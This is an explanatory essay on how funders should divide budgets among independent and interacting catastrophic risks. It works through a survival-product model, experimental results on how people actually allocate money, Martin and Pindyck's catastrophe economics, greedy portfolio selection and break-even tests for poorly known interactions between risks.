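AI safeguards and biosecurity are fairly easy to compare when both reduce the same epidemic risk. Dividing money among separate dangers is harder, because the value of work on one depends on the odds of surviving the rest. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide a budget among independent existential risks, then tests whether people find it.

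### The model

Two numbers describe each risk. The first, s, is the chance that humanity survives it without further spending. The second, a, is how much each unit of money adds to that chance. Spending an amount v on a risk therefore raises the survival chance to s + av, and the aim is to maximise the chance of surviving every risk, which is the product of the separate chances:

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

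The amounts v must add up to the budget T. Besides independence, the model assumes that the last dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the first, and that spending the whole budget on any one risk would not eliminate it.

A little algebra shows what should set the priorities. Since s + av equals a × (s/a + v), the product can be rewritten as

S = (a₁ × a₂ × …) × (s₁/a₁ + v₁) × (s₂/a₂ + v₂) × …

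Spending can't change the first bracket, so each risk affects the decision only through its ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call its complacency. This ratio is the amount of money it would take, at the current rate, to raise the survival chance from zero to its present level. The remaining brackets always add up to the sum of the ratios plus the budget, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The funder should therefore start with the risk that has the lowest ratio, spend on it until its bracket matches the next lowest, then raise both together, and so on until the money runs out.

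As a formula, the amount for each risk that receives money is

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the risk's ratio, k is the number of risks that receive money, and c̄ is the average ratio among those k. Each funded risk gets an equal share, plus or minus the distance of its ratio from the average. To find k, apply the formula to all the risks, drop the one with the highest ratio if its amount comes out at zero or below, and repeat.

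If the budget is 1 and two risks have survival chances of 0.5 and 0.6, each with a = 0.2, the ratios of survival chance to a are 2.5 and 3, and their average is 2.75. The first risk gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Spending on first and second risk | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
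| 1 and 0 | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 65% | 65% | 42.25% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% |

A third risk with a survival chance of 0.7 and the same a has a ratio of 3.5. The best spending on the first two risks raises their brackets only to 3.25, which is below 3.5, so the third risk gets nothing until the budget exceeds 1.5.

In the two-risk example, an even split gives up only a quarter of a percentage point of a possible 12.25-point gain. It gives up far more when the ratios are far apart. Suppose the full budget could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 10% to 50%, or the chance of surviving another from 90% to 95%. Humanity starts with a 9% chance of surviving both. Spending everything on the first risk raises that to 45%, while an even split raises it to about 28%.

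The rule can look odd because it sometimes favors the smaller improvement. Elga and colleagues compare raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% with raising another from 40% to 80%. The second option adds more percentage points, but it leaves humanity with a 4% × 80% = 3.2% chance of surviving both risks, while the first leaves a 9% × 40% = 3.6% chance. The first is better because the chance of surviving both is the product of the two survival chances, and the first option multiplies one of them by 2.25 while the second only doubles the other. If the funder can divide the money, the formula gives 60% to the first risk and 40% to the second, for a 3.92% chance of surviving both.

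### How people divided $100 million

In November 2023, Elga and colleagues asked American volunteers from an online research platform to act as director of an organisation that works on existential risk. Each had to divide $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them occurred. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Each person solved six of 120 such problems, which used randomly generated figures. Of 1,199 recruits, 783 finished and passed an attention check.

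On average, participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of that gap may come from averaging, because if half the participants put everything on one risk and half on another, the mean allocation looks balanced even though nobody's was.

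Participants also gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. To measure this, the researchers fitted a formula to participants' choices and, separately, to the best allocations. In the formula, a risk gets more money if humanity is less likely to survive it and if it responds well to spending, with a separate weight for each factor.

| Weight on | Best allocations | Participants |
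|---|---|---|
| Low survival chance | 3.63 | 0.97 |
| Response to spending | 2.98 | 2.39 |

People gave responsiveness about four-fifths of its proper weight, and survival chances about a quarter of theirs. They didn't put everything on the most responsive risk, as they should have if they were trying to maximise the sum of the survival chances. Misreading the task in that way therefore doesn't seem to explain the error.

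Perhaps people found the ratio hard to work out. In January 2024 the researchers gave the same 120 problems to new volunteers in two other wordings. One group, of whom 797 finished and passed the attention check, read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. The other group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, so most of the arithmetic was already done. Only 492 of its 1,203 recruits finished and passed. In this group 59% failed the check, compared with about a third in the other versions, so the extra number seems to have confused people.

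Neither wording helped. Average allocations closely tracked those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, and the fitted weight on survival chances was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. These correlations and weights are better evidence than some of the paper's tests for an effect of wording, which compare the overall mean of the three budget shares. That mean is always one third, so these tests cannot detect a difference between groups.

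The three groups comprised 2,072 members of the public, who solved abstract problems. Elga and colleagues say that researchers should repeat the work with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions about how societies behave. They also suggest a remedy, which they did not test. Staff usually show a decision-maker a list of projects, each with its own risk reduction per dollar. Staff could instead present several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, and the decision-maker would only have to pick the one with the largest reduction.

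### Grilo's objection

When Elga posted the results on an online forum, Vasco Grilo commented that the paper's main example describes a desperate situation. Its three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity has a 0.08% chance of surviving all three before any spending. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%, and argued that multiplying the survival chances hardly matters in that case.

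Let the two risks be r₁ and r₂, and suppose that spending reduces them by d₁ and d₂. The chance of surviving both rises by

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂

If neither risk exceeds 10%, the factors in brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and the last term is tiny when spending is modest, so the gain is close to d₁ + d₂. For example, with risks of 10% and 3%, cutting each by one percentage point raises the survival chance by 1.88 points, compared with 2 points from simple addition. Grilo concluded that, leaving diminishing returns aside, all the money should go wherever a dollar removes the most risk.

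Elga accepted most of this and estimated the size of the remaining effect. Raising the chance of surviving the first risk by a small amount x increases overall survival by x × s₂, while the same improvement to the second increases it by x × s₁. Improving the first is therefore worth s₂/s₁ times as much. If the survival chances are 90% for the first risk and 99% for the second, it is worth 10% more. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest once survival chances exceed 90%, and noted that Ord says much the same in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, where he writes that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero.

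The effect is large when the risks are large. Suppose two independent catastrophes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the chance of at least one is 91%. Eliminating the larger risk lowers that chance by 81 percentage points, while eliminating the smaller lowers it by only one, even though the larger risk is just nine times the smaller.

So how much the model matters depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. The table compares lowering the AI risk by one percentage point with lowering the risk from engineered pandemics by one point from 3%, which is roughly Ord's estimate.

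| Risk from AI | Extra value of a point off the AI risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | −1% |
| 10% (Ord) | 8% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% (Irving) | 94% |
| 90% | 870% |

Other independent risks don't affect these figures, because each one lowers the value of both projects by the same proportion and so leaves their ratio unchanged.

At Ord's estimates, the multiplicative and additive rules would lead a funder to choose different risks only if a dollar spent on pandemics removed between 0% and 8% more risk than a dollar spent on AI. Nobody can measure cost-effectiveness that finely. The experts and generalists who forecast nuclear catastrophe differed by a factor of five on the size of the risk alone. A funder who shares Ord's view of AI can safely use the additive rule, but for one who shares Irving's view, it would undervalue AI work by nearly half.

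Grilo's advice to fund only one risk also follows from the original formula when risks are small and the budget is limited. Suppose the full budget would take one percentage point off either the 10% risk or the 3% risk. The ratios are 0.90/0.01 = 90 and 0.97/0.01 = 97, so the 3% risk gets nothing unless the budget is more than seven times as large. The first example gave a 75-to-25 split because the budget could raise survival chances by twenty percentage points, which few funders can do.

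### Diminishing returns

The assumption that every dollar achieves as much as the last is convenient but, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge, usually false, because the cheapest projects run out. When returns diminish, the funder should move money between risks until the next dollar would raise the chance of surviving each funded risk by the same proportion. Diminishing returns can therefore justify splitting a budget even when all the risks are small.

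Suppose each unit of money halves whichever risk it goes to, starting from 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics. The first unit would remove 5 percentage points of AI risk or 1.5 of pandemic risk, so it should go to AI. After about 1.74 units, the AI risk has also fallen to 3%, and the remaining money should be split equally. With four units in all, the best split is 2.87 for AI and 1.13 for pandemics.

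| Split of four units | AI risk | Pandemic risk | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 10% | 3% | 12.7% |
| All on AI | 0.6% | 3% | 3.6% |
| Two each | 2.5% | 0.75% | 3.2% |
| 2.87 and 1.13 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

In this example, the additive and multiplicative rules give the same split, since under both the funder spends on the larger remaining risk until the two risks are equal. The even split that participants lost marks for in the experiments still achieves about 95% of the possible reduction here.

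The calculation applies to everyone's spending combined. If nobody else were spending anything, a foundation with one unit to give should put all of it into AI. If governments had already spent three units on AI and none on pandemics, the AI risk would be 1.25%, and the foundation should give to pandemic work instead. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord reasons this way in *The Precipice*: work out the ideal division of the world's resources, then give to bring the actual division closer to it.

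Ord proposes a principle of proportionality for the ideal division. If all risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, each should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. For independent risks of 10%, 3% and 1%, that means about 73%, 20% and 7% of the money. The principle would hold, for example, if each doubling of spending on a risk achieved a benefit proportional to the risk's contribution. The next dollar's benefit would then be proportional to the contribution divided by the amount already spent, so it would be equal across risks only when spending is proportional to contribution. The principle fails under the halving assumption, because AI's share of the money falls towards a half as the budget grows.

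*A critique of The Precipice* traces the principle to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which states it as a conjecture. The critique also questions whether tractability is unknown in the relevant sense. Scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and most of the obstacles are in engineering and policy, whereas researchers disagree about how a disaster from misaligned AI would unfold. That seems a fair reason to expect less from an average dollar spent on AI, which would mean a lower value of a in the model. At Ord's estimates, a 20% difference in a would outweigh the 8% correction for multiplication.

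Ord suggests in a footnote that it may take similar resources to change the odds of any event by a given factor. The same effort would then reduce middling risks by the most percentage points. Cutting the odds by a tenth lowers a 50% risk by 2.6 points but a 90% risk by only 1.0. If humanity faces both, though, working on the 90% risk helps more. The chance of surviving both is 5%, which rises to 5.26% with work on the 50% risk and to 5.49% with work on the 90% risk. Under Ord's assumption, the gain in overall survival is roughly proportional to the size of the risk, however large it is, so middling risks should not get special priority in the budget.

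### A comparison with missile defence

Military planners face a similar problem when several missiles approach a ship and a single hit could sink it. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a commander who fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round, sees which missiles are left, and fires again. If each interceptor fails against a given missile with probability q, then x interceptors all fail with probability qˣ. The chance of stopping every missile in one round is the product of the terms (1 − qˣ), one for each missile. This product reflects both the need to stop every missile and the diminishing returns from firing more interceptors at the same one.

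Suppose a commander has six interceptors to fire in one round at two missiles. Each interceptor has a 0.5 probability of failing against the easier missile and 0.8 against the harder one. Firing three at each missile gives a 42.7% chance of stopping both, while firing two at the easier missile and four at the harder one gives 44.3%. Firing all six at one missile gives no chance of stopping both, because the other gets through.

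Chen and colleagues show that dividing fire evenly is the best policy when the missiles are equally hard to stop, and they consider it a principled choice when the commander doesn't know which are harder. An even split does less well when the commander must stop every missile by a deadline than when the aim is to finish quickly on average. With two missiles, the best first round puts more of its fire on the harder one as the deadline gets further away.

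These results partly justify what the participants did. An even split is a sensible habit for someone who can't tell which risk responds best to money, which is usually the case outside a laboratory. Their mistake was to keep splitting evenly after the researchers had told them the figures. The comparison with missiles is limited, though, because neglecting an existential risk is much less dangerous than neglecting a missile. A missile that nobody fires at will hit the ship, but humanity would probably survive most existential risks this century even if nobody worked on them. A commander also learns the result of each round within minutes, while funders rarely get such clear feedback.

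### Severity and causal links

Multiplying survival chances makes sense only if every failure is about equally bad. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* notes that comparing dangers by their share of the total assumes they differ in probability but not in severity. That is reasonable for extinction, because a second cause of extinction would do no further harm. It is much less reasonable for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover, since a later war would still do great additional harm. A funder who wants to prevent deaths from such disasters should add up the expected losses instead.

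The assumption of independence is a more serious limitation. In the model, money spent on one risk never changes the chance of surviving another, which rules out projects that reduce several risks and causal links between risks. Elga and colleagues mention causal structure only as something that might change how people approach the task.

Great-power war shows how much this can leave out. 80,000 Hours' lowest estimate of the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century is 0.05%. A project that cut the chance of war by a tenth would therefore directly remove 0.005 percentage points of risk. But suppose, as in the earlier example based on Ord's guess, that war has a one in three chance of happening and would raise the risk from AI by five percentage points. The project would then also remove about 0.17 points of AI risk, making its total effect roughly 34 times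 its direct effect. The five-point rise is only an assumption, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the project would be worth more than four times what the model implies. That is a far larger correction than the 10% or 24% in Elga's reply to Grilo.

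## What changes when projects are large or reduce several risks at once?

The survival model takes the budget as given and ignores what else the money could buy. That is reasonable for a foundation with $100 million, but a government programme that takes several per cent of a country's income leaves people noticeably poorer, which changes what the next programme is worth. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society may therefore be right not to avert some catastrophes, even if averting each one, assessed separately, is worth more than it costs.

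### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of present and future consumption that people would give up to avoid it. This share depends on risk aversion, η, which describes how much more an extra dollar matters to someone who has become poorer. If η is 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much. The welfare from consuming an amount C is then −1/C, which is always negative, and a figure closer to zero is better.

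Their simplest example has two periods, today and later. Consumption would be 1 in both, but two catastrophes are certain to strike before the later period unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so the two together leave a quarter. If preventing them were free, total welfare would be:

- neither averted: −1/1 − 1/0.25 = −5
- one averted: −1/1 − 1/0.5 = −3
- both averted: −1/1 − 1/1 = −2

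Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods divides welfare by 1 − w. Society would give up to 40% of consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other remains, because −3/0.6 = −5. It would give up to 60% to avert both, because −2/0.4 = −5. If only one catastrophe had existed, society would have given up to 33% to avert it, because −2/0.67 = −3.

Background risk, meaning the other dangers that remain, causes the rise from 33% to 40%. A second catastrophe makes the future poorer, so the first destroys fewer dollars, but people need each of those dollars more. If η is above 1, the greater need outweighs the smaller loss.

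Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption.

| Choice | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5 |
| Avert one | −3/0.65 = −4.62 |
| Avert both | −2/0.65² = −4.73 |

If society would pay 40% to avert either of two catastrophes, and averting each costs 35%, each project passes a separate cost-benefit test, but averting exactly one is best. The 40% figure applies only if the other catastrophe will still happen. Once society has averted one, averting the other is worth just 33%, which is less than it costs.

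An analyst who ignored the other catastrophe would make the opposite mistake. Each project would seem to be worth 33% but cost 35%, so society would avert neither and end up with the worst outcome in the table.

The two projects are substitutes even if we ignore their costs. Either one alone raises welfare by 2, but together they raise it by only 3, so the interaction term is −1. For extinction risks the term is positive, because work on one risk is worth more when humanity is likely to survive the others. The same two projects could therefore be substitutes for a government that wants to protect living standards and complements for a funder who wants to prevent extinction.

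### Benefits add and costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random, can happen more than once, and occur independently of one another. Each permanently cuts consumption by a random share, after which growth resumes from the lower level. To compare projects, they convert willingness to pay w and cost τ, both shares of consumption, into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

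The benefits B of different projects add up, but the costs multiply, because each new tax falls on people whom the earlier taxes have already made poorer. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

V = (1 + sum of the B's) / (product of the (1 + K)'s)

Doing nothing gives V = 1. If society has already decided to avert one catastrophe, with benefit B₁, averting another is worthwhile only if

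B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

Testing each project separately would require only that B₂/K₂ exceed 1. In one of their cases, η is 3, and society would pay 60% of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20% to avert another. The smaller project costs only 10%, and its ratio of benefit to cost is about 2.4. But B₁ is 5.25, so the ratio would have to exceed 6.25. After averting the larger catastrophe, society would pay only another 4.3% to avert the smaller one, which is less than the project's 10% cost.

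Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces a long list of minor catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Tested separately, every project would pass, however long the list. But the best number to avert is 17 if η is 2, nine if η is 3 and six if η is 4.

The ordinary rule does work when η is exactly 1, a case economists call logarithmic utility. Losing a given percentage of consumption then hurts equally at any level of wealth, so one project doesn't affect the value of another. In the two-period example, society would pay 29% to avert either catastrophe, whether or not the other existed. Martin and Pindyck note that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts η between 2 and 5, but they treat it as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value.

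### Choosing the best project first

The natural approach of repeatedly funding the best project and reassessing the rest can select the wrong set, as an example from Martin and Pindyck shows. One large project costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Two identical smaller projects each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths. With η at 2, the large project has B = 1 and K = 0.5, while each smaller one has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

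| Projects chosen | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.6/1.25 = 1.28 |
| Large | 2/1.5 = 1.33 |
| Large and one small | 2.6/1.875 = 1.39 |
| Both small | 2.2/1.5625 = 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2/2.34 = 1.37 |

When η is 2, a set with V = 1.33 is as good for society as a permanent 33% rise in consumption. The large project is the best single project. Someone who started with it would add one small project, raising V to 1.39, and then stop, because adding the other would lower V to 1.37. The best set is the two small projects without the large one. Together they cost 36% of consumption, barely more than the large project's 33%, and bring a benefit of 1.2, compared with 1 for the large project.

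The mistake costs about 1.5% of consumption, and it depends on the projects being huge. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014), an earlier draft, adds that society should carry out all three if the costs and benefits are small enough, and dividing every cost and benefit by ten is sufficient.

### Seven catastrophes

To show how the method might work in practice, Martin and Pindyck applied it to seven dangers. The table gives their estimates, including the willingness to pay to avert each danger while the other six remain.

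| Catastrophe | Events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert if η = 2? | Avert if η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
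| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

Each of the seven projects is worth doing when judged alone, at both levels of risk aversion, but doing all seven is never best in this table. Climate and bioterrorism change places as risk aversion rises because a more risk-averse society gives more weight to the largest losses. A climate catastrophe is rare and very damaging, while a bioterrorist attack is ten times as frequent and does much less harm.

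If η is 2, averting all seven instead of the best five would leave society worse off by about 1% of consumption. If η is 4, the loss is about 2%. Some of these choices are close. At η = 4, storms are excluded by so little that a slightly lower cost of averting them would reverse the result.

The inputs cannot support such fine distinctions. Martin and Pindyck call them rough and largely illustrative. For the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism, they averaged estimates of 7% and 0.5%. They knew of no estimate of the cost of preventing a severe pandemic, so they guessed 2% of consumption. Only the figures for the frequency and economic damage of floods, storms and earthquakes rest on much data. The best set also changes with how much society discounts the future.

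### Deaths, extinction and AI

A pandemic does most of its harm by killing people, which a model of consumption can't represent directly. Martin and Pindyck treated an outbreak that killed 3.5% of the population as equivalent to a 17.5% loss of consumption. They later modelled deaths directly, alongside the risk of deep recessions, in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019).

By one estimate, society would pay about 10% of consumption to be rid of pandemics on the scale of the 1918 flu, with one striking every 50 years on average. About 40% of that figure comes from background risk, because pandemics are a greater threat to a society that also expects recessions. The formula for V no longer holds when some catastrophes kill people and others only make them poorer. Finding the best policy then requires calculating welfare separately for averting neither danger, each one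 alone, and both.

The 10% figure depends on valuing a life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, which is about average for studies of what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death. At that value, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the value of everything the country is expected to produce in the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that a multiple of seven overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives. With a multiple of two or three, they still get 4% to 9% of consumption.

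Neither paper covers extinction. In both models, some people always survive and the economy grows again. If η is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so under the formulas society should give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of total loss. Even without total loss, the 2015 calculations give no finite answer once η reaches 5 for a climate catastrophe, whose losses are assumed to be usually moderate but occasionally enormous. The 2015 paper also does not include nuclear war, asteroids or AI among its dangers.

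For most funders of AI safety, the cost side of the argument hardly matters. The 2018 budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion, or roughly 0.06% of American consumption. Taxes on that scale don't make people noticeably poorer. The cost side would matter if governments considered measures such as a long halt to AI development, which could reduce consumption by several per cent.

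The benefits of earlier projects affect the value of small projects too. In the seven-catastrophe illustration with η at 2, the value of a small further project is proportional to its own benefit divided by 1 plus the total benefit of the projects society has already done. Averting the five catastrophes it is best to avert raises that divisor from 1 to about 1.45. A small project against climate catastrophe would then be worth about 31% less than before, even though neither the project nor the climate had changed.

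Governments can also spread large programmes over many years. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) extends the 2015 model to cover this case. Society adjusts its spending on each danger continuously, so each decision is small even if the total is large. In the long run, society may eliminate a danger, partly reduce it or ignore it, and it does less the more it discounts the future. Gradual spending lets a government choose how much to reduce each danger, but the government still has to plan for all of them together because the money comes from the same income.

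### One policy that reduces several catastrophes

Some measures reduce more than one risk. Better intelligence on terrorist groups, for example, could help prevent both nuclear and biological attacks. If one measure would stop both kinds of attack, Martin and Pindyck merge them into a single catastrophe called "terrorist attack". Its frequency is the sum of the two original frequencies, and its damage is sometimes that of a nuclear attack and sometimes that of a biological one. The rest of the method stays the same.

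The approach also works if the measure is only partly effective. Suppose it prevents a share p₁ of nuclear attacks and a share p₂ of biological ones. Martin and Pindyck split each type into the attacks that the measure would stop and those it wouldn't, then merge the preventable attacks into one catastrophe. The benefit of the policy is

B = p₁B₁ + p₂B₂

Society pays only once for a policy that reduces several risks, which can change whether averting one of them is worthwhile. At η = 4, averting bioterrorism with a separate programme costs 3% of consumption and isn't worth it. But society would already be paying to avert nuclear terrorism, and both programmes need surveillance and intelligence. Extending the nuclear terrorism programme to cover biological attacks would be worthwhile if it added less than about 1.9% of consumption to the cost.

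This method covers projects that reduce several risks at once, but not causal links between risks, such as a war making a pandemic more likely. An analyst would have to add the indirect benefits of preventing war separately, or use a model like the one for climate tipping points.

Sepasspour (2023) points out in *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* that nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and advanced technologies share drivers, including geopolitical competition and technological progress. Projects that act on a shared driver are easy to overlook if each danger has its own department. Suppose four projects cost the same. One improves relations between great powers, and each of the others addresses a single danger. The table gives invented risk reductions in percentage points.

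| Project | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Pandemic specialist | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Nuclear specialist | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Great-power relations | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Each department would reject the diplomatic project, even though it has the largest total effect, because the department's own specialist does twice as much to reduce the danger that department handles. A funder can avoid this mistake by adding up each project's effects on every danger before ranking the projects. However, the evidence for a broad project is usually weaker. If the diplomatic project achieved a fifth less than expected, it would fall behind the AI specialist.

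### When picking one project at a time works

Most funders approve grants one at a time, and a mathematical theorem from 1978 shows when this is fairly safe. Suppose a funder can afford K projects. The funder takes the one that reduces risk most, then the one that adds most to it, and continues until the money runs out. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. The theorem guarantees that the chosen set achieves at least

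1 − ((K − 1)/K)^K

of the largest reduction that any K projects could achieve. That is 75% for two projects, 70% for three and never less than 63%, however many there are.

The guarantee has four conditions:

- A project never adds more when the funder has already chosen others, so no projects are complements.
- Adding a project never makes the result worse.
- The projects all cost the same, or the limit is simply on how many the funder can choose.
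- The funder can work out what each remaining project would add and does so again after every choice.

Suppose four sources of epidemic risk each contribute one percentage point, and a fifth contributes 0.1. Project A removes sources 2, 3 and 5, project B removes sources 1 and 2, and project C removes sources 3 and 4. A greedy funder who can afford two projects starts with A, which removes 2.1 points. Adding either B or C then removes one more point, for a total of 3.1. The best pair is B and C, which together remove 4 points. The greedy choice achieves 78% of that, close to the guaranteed minimum of 75%.

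Biosecurity and AI safeguards that prevent some of the same epidemics are substitutes, so after funding one, a funder has to re-estimate how much the other would add. A funder who ranked projects by what each achieves alone, and never revised the ranking, might pay for two that prevent the same epidemics.

Martin and Pindyck's three projects are also substitutes, but they do not meet all the theorem's conditions. The projects have different costs, and adding the last one lowers welfare because society has to pay for it. The theorem better fits a funder who has already set aside a fixed budget, since an extra project within that budget rarely does harm.

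Ranking projects by cost-effectiveness can cause serious errors when their costs differ, even if none of them are complements. Suppose a funder has 10 units of money. One project costs 1 unit and removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, and another costs all 10 and removes 1.0. The cheaper project removes twice as much risk per unit, so a funder who ranks by cost-effectiveness buys it first. The funder then can't afford the other project and removes only a fifth of the risk it could have. A simple precaution is to compare the final list with the best single project the whole budget could buy.

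### When projects need each other

There is no such guarantee for complements. Suppose three projects cost the same and a funder can afford two. One trains hospital staff, one detects outbreaks early, and one builds a factory that can produce vaccines quickly. Early detection achieves little if no vaccine follows, and the factory achieves little if the outbreak is detected too late. The risk reductions, again invented, are in percentage points.

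| Projects funded | Risk reduction |
|---|---|
| Hospital training | 0.30 |
| Early detection | 0.05 |
| Vaccine factory | 0.05 |
| Hospital training and early detection | 0.35 |
| Hospital training and vaccine factory | 0.35 |
| Early detection and vaccine factory | 1.00 |

The greedy method starts with hospital training and then adds either of the others, removing 0.35 points in total. The best pair, detection and the factory, removes 1.00, nearly three times as much. Their interaction term is 1.00 − (0.05 + 0.05) = +0.90. The shortfall can be far worse. If detection and the factory removed nothing alone but still removed 1.00 together, and hospital training removed only 0.01, the greedy method would still start with training and achieve 1% of the possible reduction.

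The same problem arises when two funders can each afford one project. If one has already paid for hospital training, the other can add only 0.05 points, whichever project it chooses. To reach 1.00, they have to agree beforehand that one will pay for detection and the other for the factory. A funder who expects to make both grants in successive years faces a milder version of the problem, because the first grant looks like a failure until the second takes effect.

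### Comparing whole portfolios

The sure way to find the best set of projects is to estimate the result of every affordable combination. This is easy for three projects, but each added project doubles the number of combinations. Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes form 128 possible sets, and 20 projects form more than a million. A computer can search a million sets quickly, but estimating what each set achieves is harder, because any of the 190 pairs among 20 projects might interact.

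Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) analyse an intermediate method in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*. The funder lists every set of a small size, such as every pair, extends each one by the greedy method, and keeps the best result. The table applies their formula to a funder who chooses five projects from 20.

| Starting point | Number of starting sets | Guaranteed share of the best result |
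|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary greedy method) | 1 | 67% |
| Every single project | 20 | 75% |
| Every pair | 190 | 82% |
| Every set of three | 1,140 | 90% |
| Every set of four | 4,845 | 100% |

Nemhauser and Wolsey prove that no method requiring a similar amount of computation can guarantee more. In *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, Laitila and Moilanen (2015) derive better guarantees for the ordinary greedy method when the funder can afford at least half the candidates.

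These percentages again apply only if there are no complements, except for the last row, which amounts to checking every set. But starting from every pair also reveals any two projects that work well together, such as detection and the vaccine factory in the epidemic example. This method could still miss four projects that achieve nothing until all of them are in place, because adding a third to any two of them would bring no visible gain.

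A funder can reduce the work by using knowledge of how the projects operate. Detection and vaccine production depend on each other, so the funder can treat them as one project that costs two units and removes 1.00 points. The pair removes 0.50 points per unit, compared with 0.30 for hospital training, so even a simple ranking puts the right pair first. The funder can then choose bundles one at a time, updating the estimates after each choice. Since the bundles have different costs, the funder should also check whether a single large bundle would do better than the full set chosen this way.

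## How should funders act when the interactions are poorly known?

Funders can bundle projects only if they know which ones depend on each other. For most pairs, nobody has measured this dependence, and for AI and nuclear war, nobody has even published a forecast of it. But a funder can often choose well without a good estimate by working out how large the unknown effect would have to be to change the decision.

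### A break-even test

Suppose project A cuts total risk by 1.0 unit per dollar. Project B cuts it by 0.6 units directly, plus an unknown amount x through another risk. B is the better purchase only if

0.6 + x > 1.0, or x > 0.4

The funder doesn't need to know x, only whether it is above 0.4.

To set up this sum, the funder estimates each project's effect on the risk it targets, then lists its effects on other risks, marking each as plus or minus. Each benefit should be counted only once. If B is a vaccine project and the 0.6 already includes AI-enabled epidemics, the funder can't count those epidemics again as an AI safety benefit. A may also have indirect effects, though people tend to look for them only in the project they favour. If A removes another y units through its effects on other risks, B is the better choice only if x exceeds y by more than 0.4.

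It usually helps to break x into parts. Let A be a pandemic project and B a project that makes nuclear war less likely, and suppose B's unknown benefit comes through AI. Let k be the amount by which a nuclear war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe, and s the number of times worse the AI catastrophe would be than the war. Then x = 0.6 × k × s, and B wins if

k × s > 0.67

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the war would have to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 67 percentage points. That is far above the five or ten points in the earlier examples, so the funder can choose A without further research on k. If the AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad, perhaps because humanity could never recover from it, seven points would be enough, and it is again unclear which option is better. The choice therefore depends on how the funder values permanent losses as well as on the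 missing data.

### Harmful side effects

Harmful effects count as negative terms in the same sum. Suppose B removes 0.5 units through another risk, for a total of 1.1. If B also heightens rivalry between great powers, and this adds 0.2 units of risk, the total falls to 0.9 and A is better. The rivalry raises the break-even value of x from 0.4 to 0.6. If A heightened rivalry instead, the break-even value would be 0.2.

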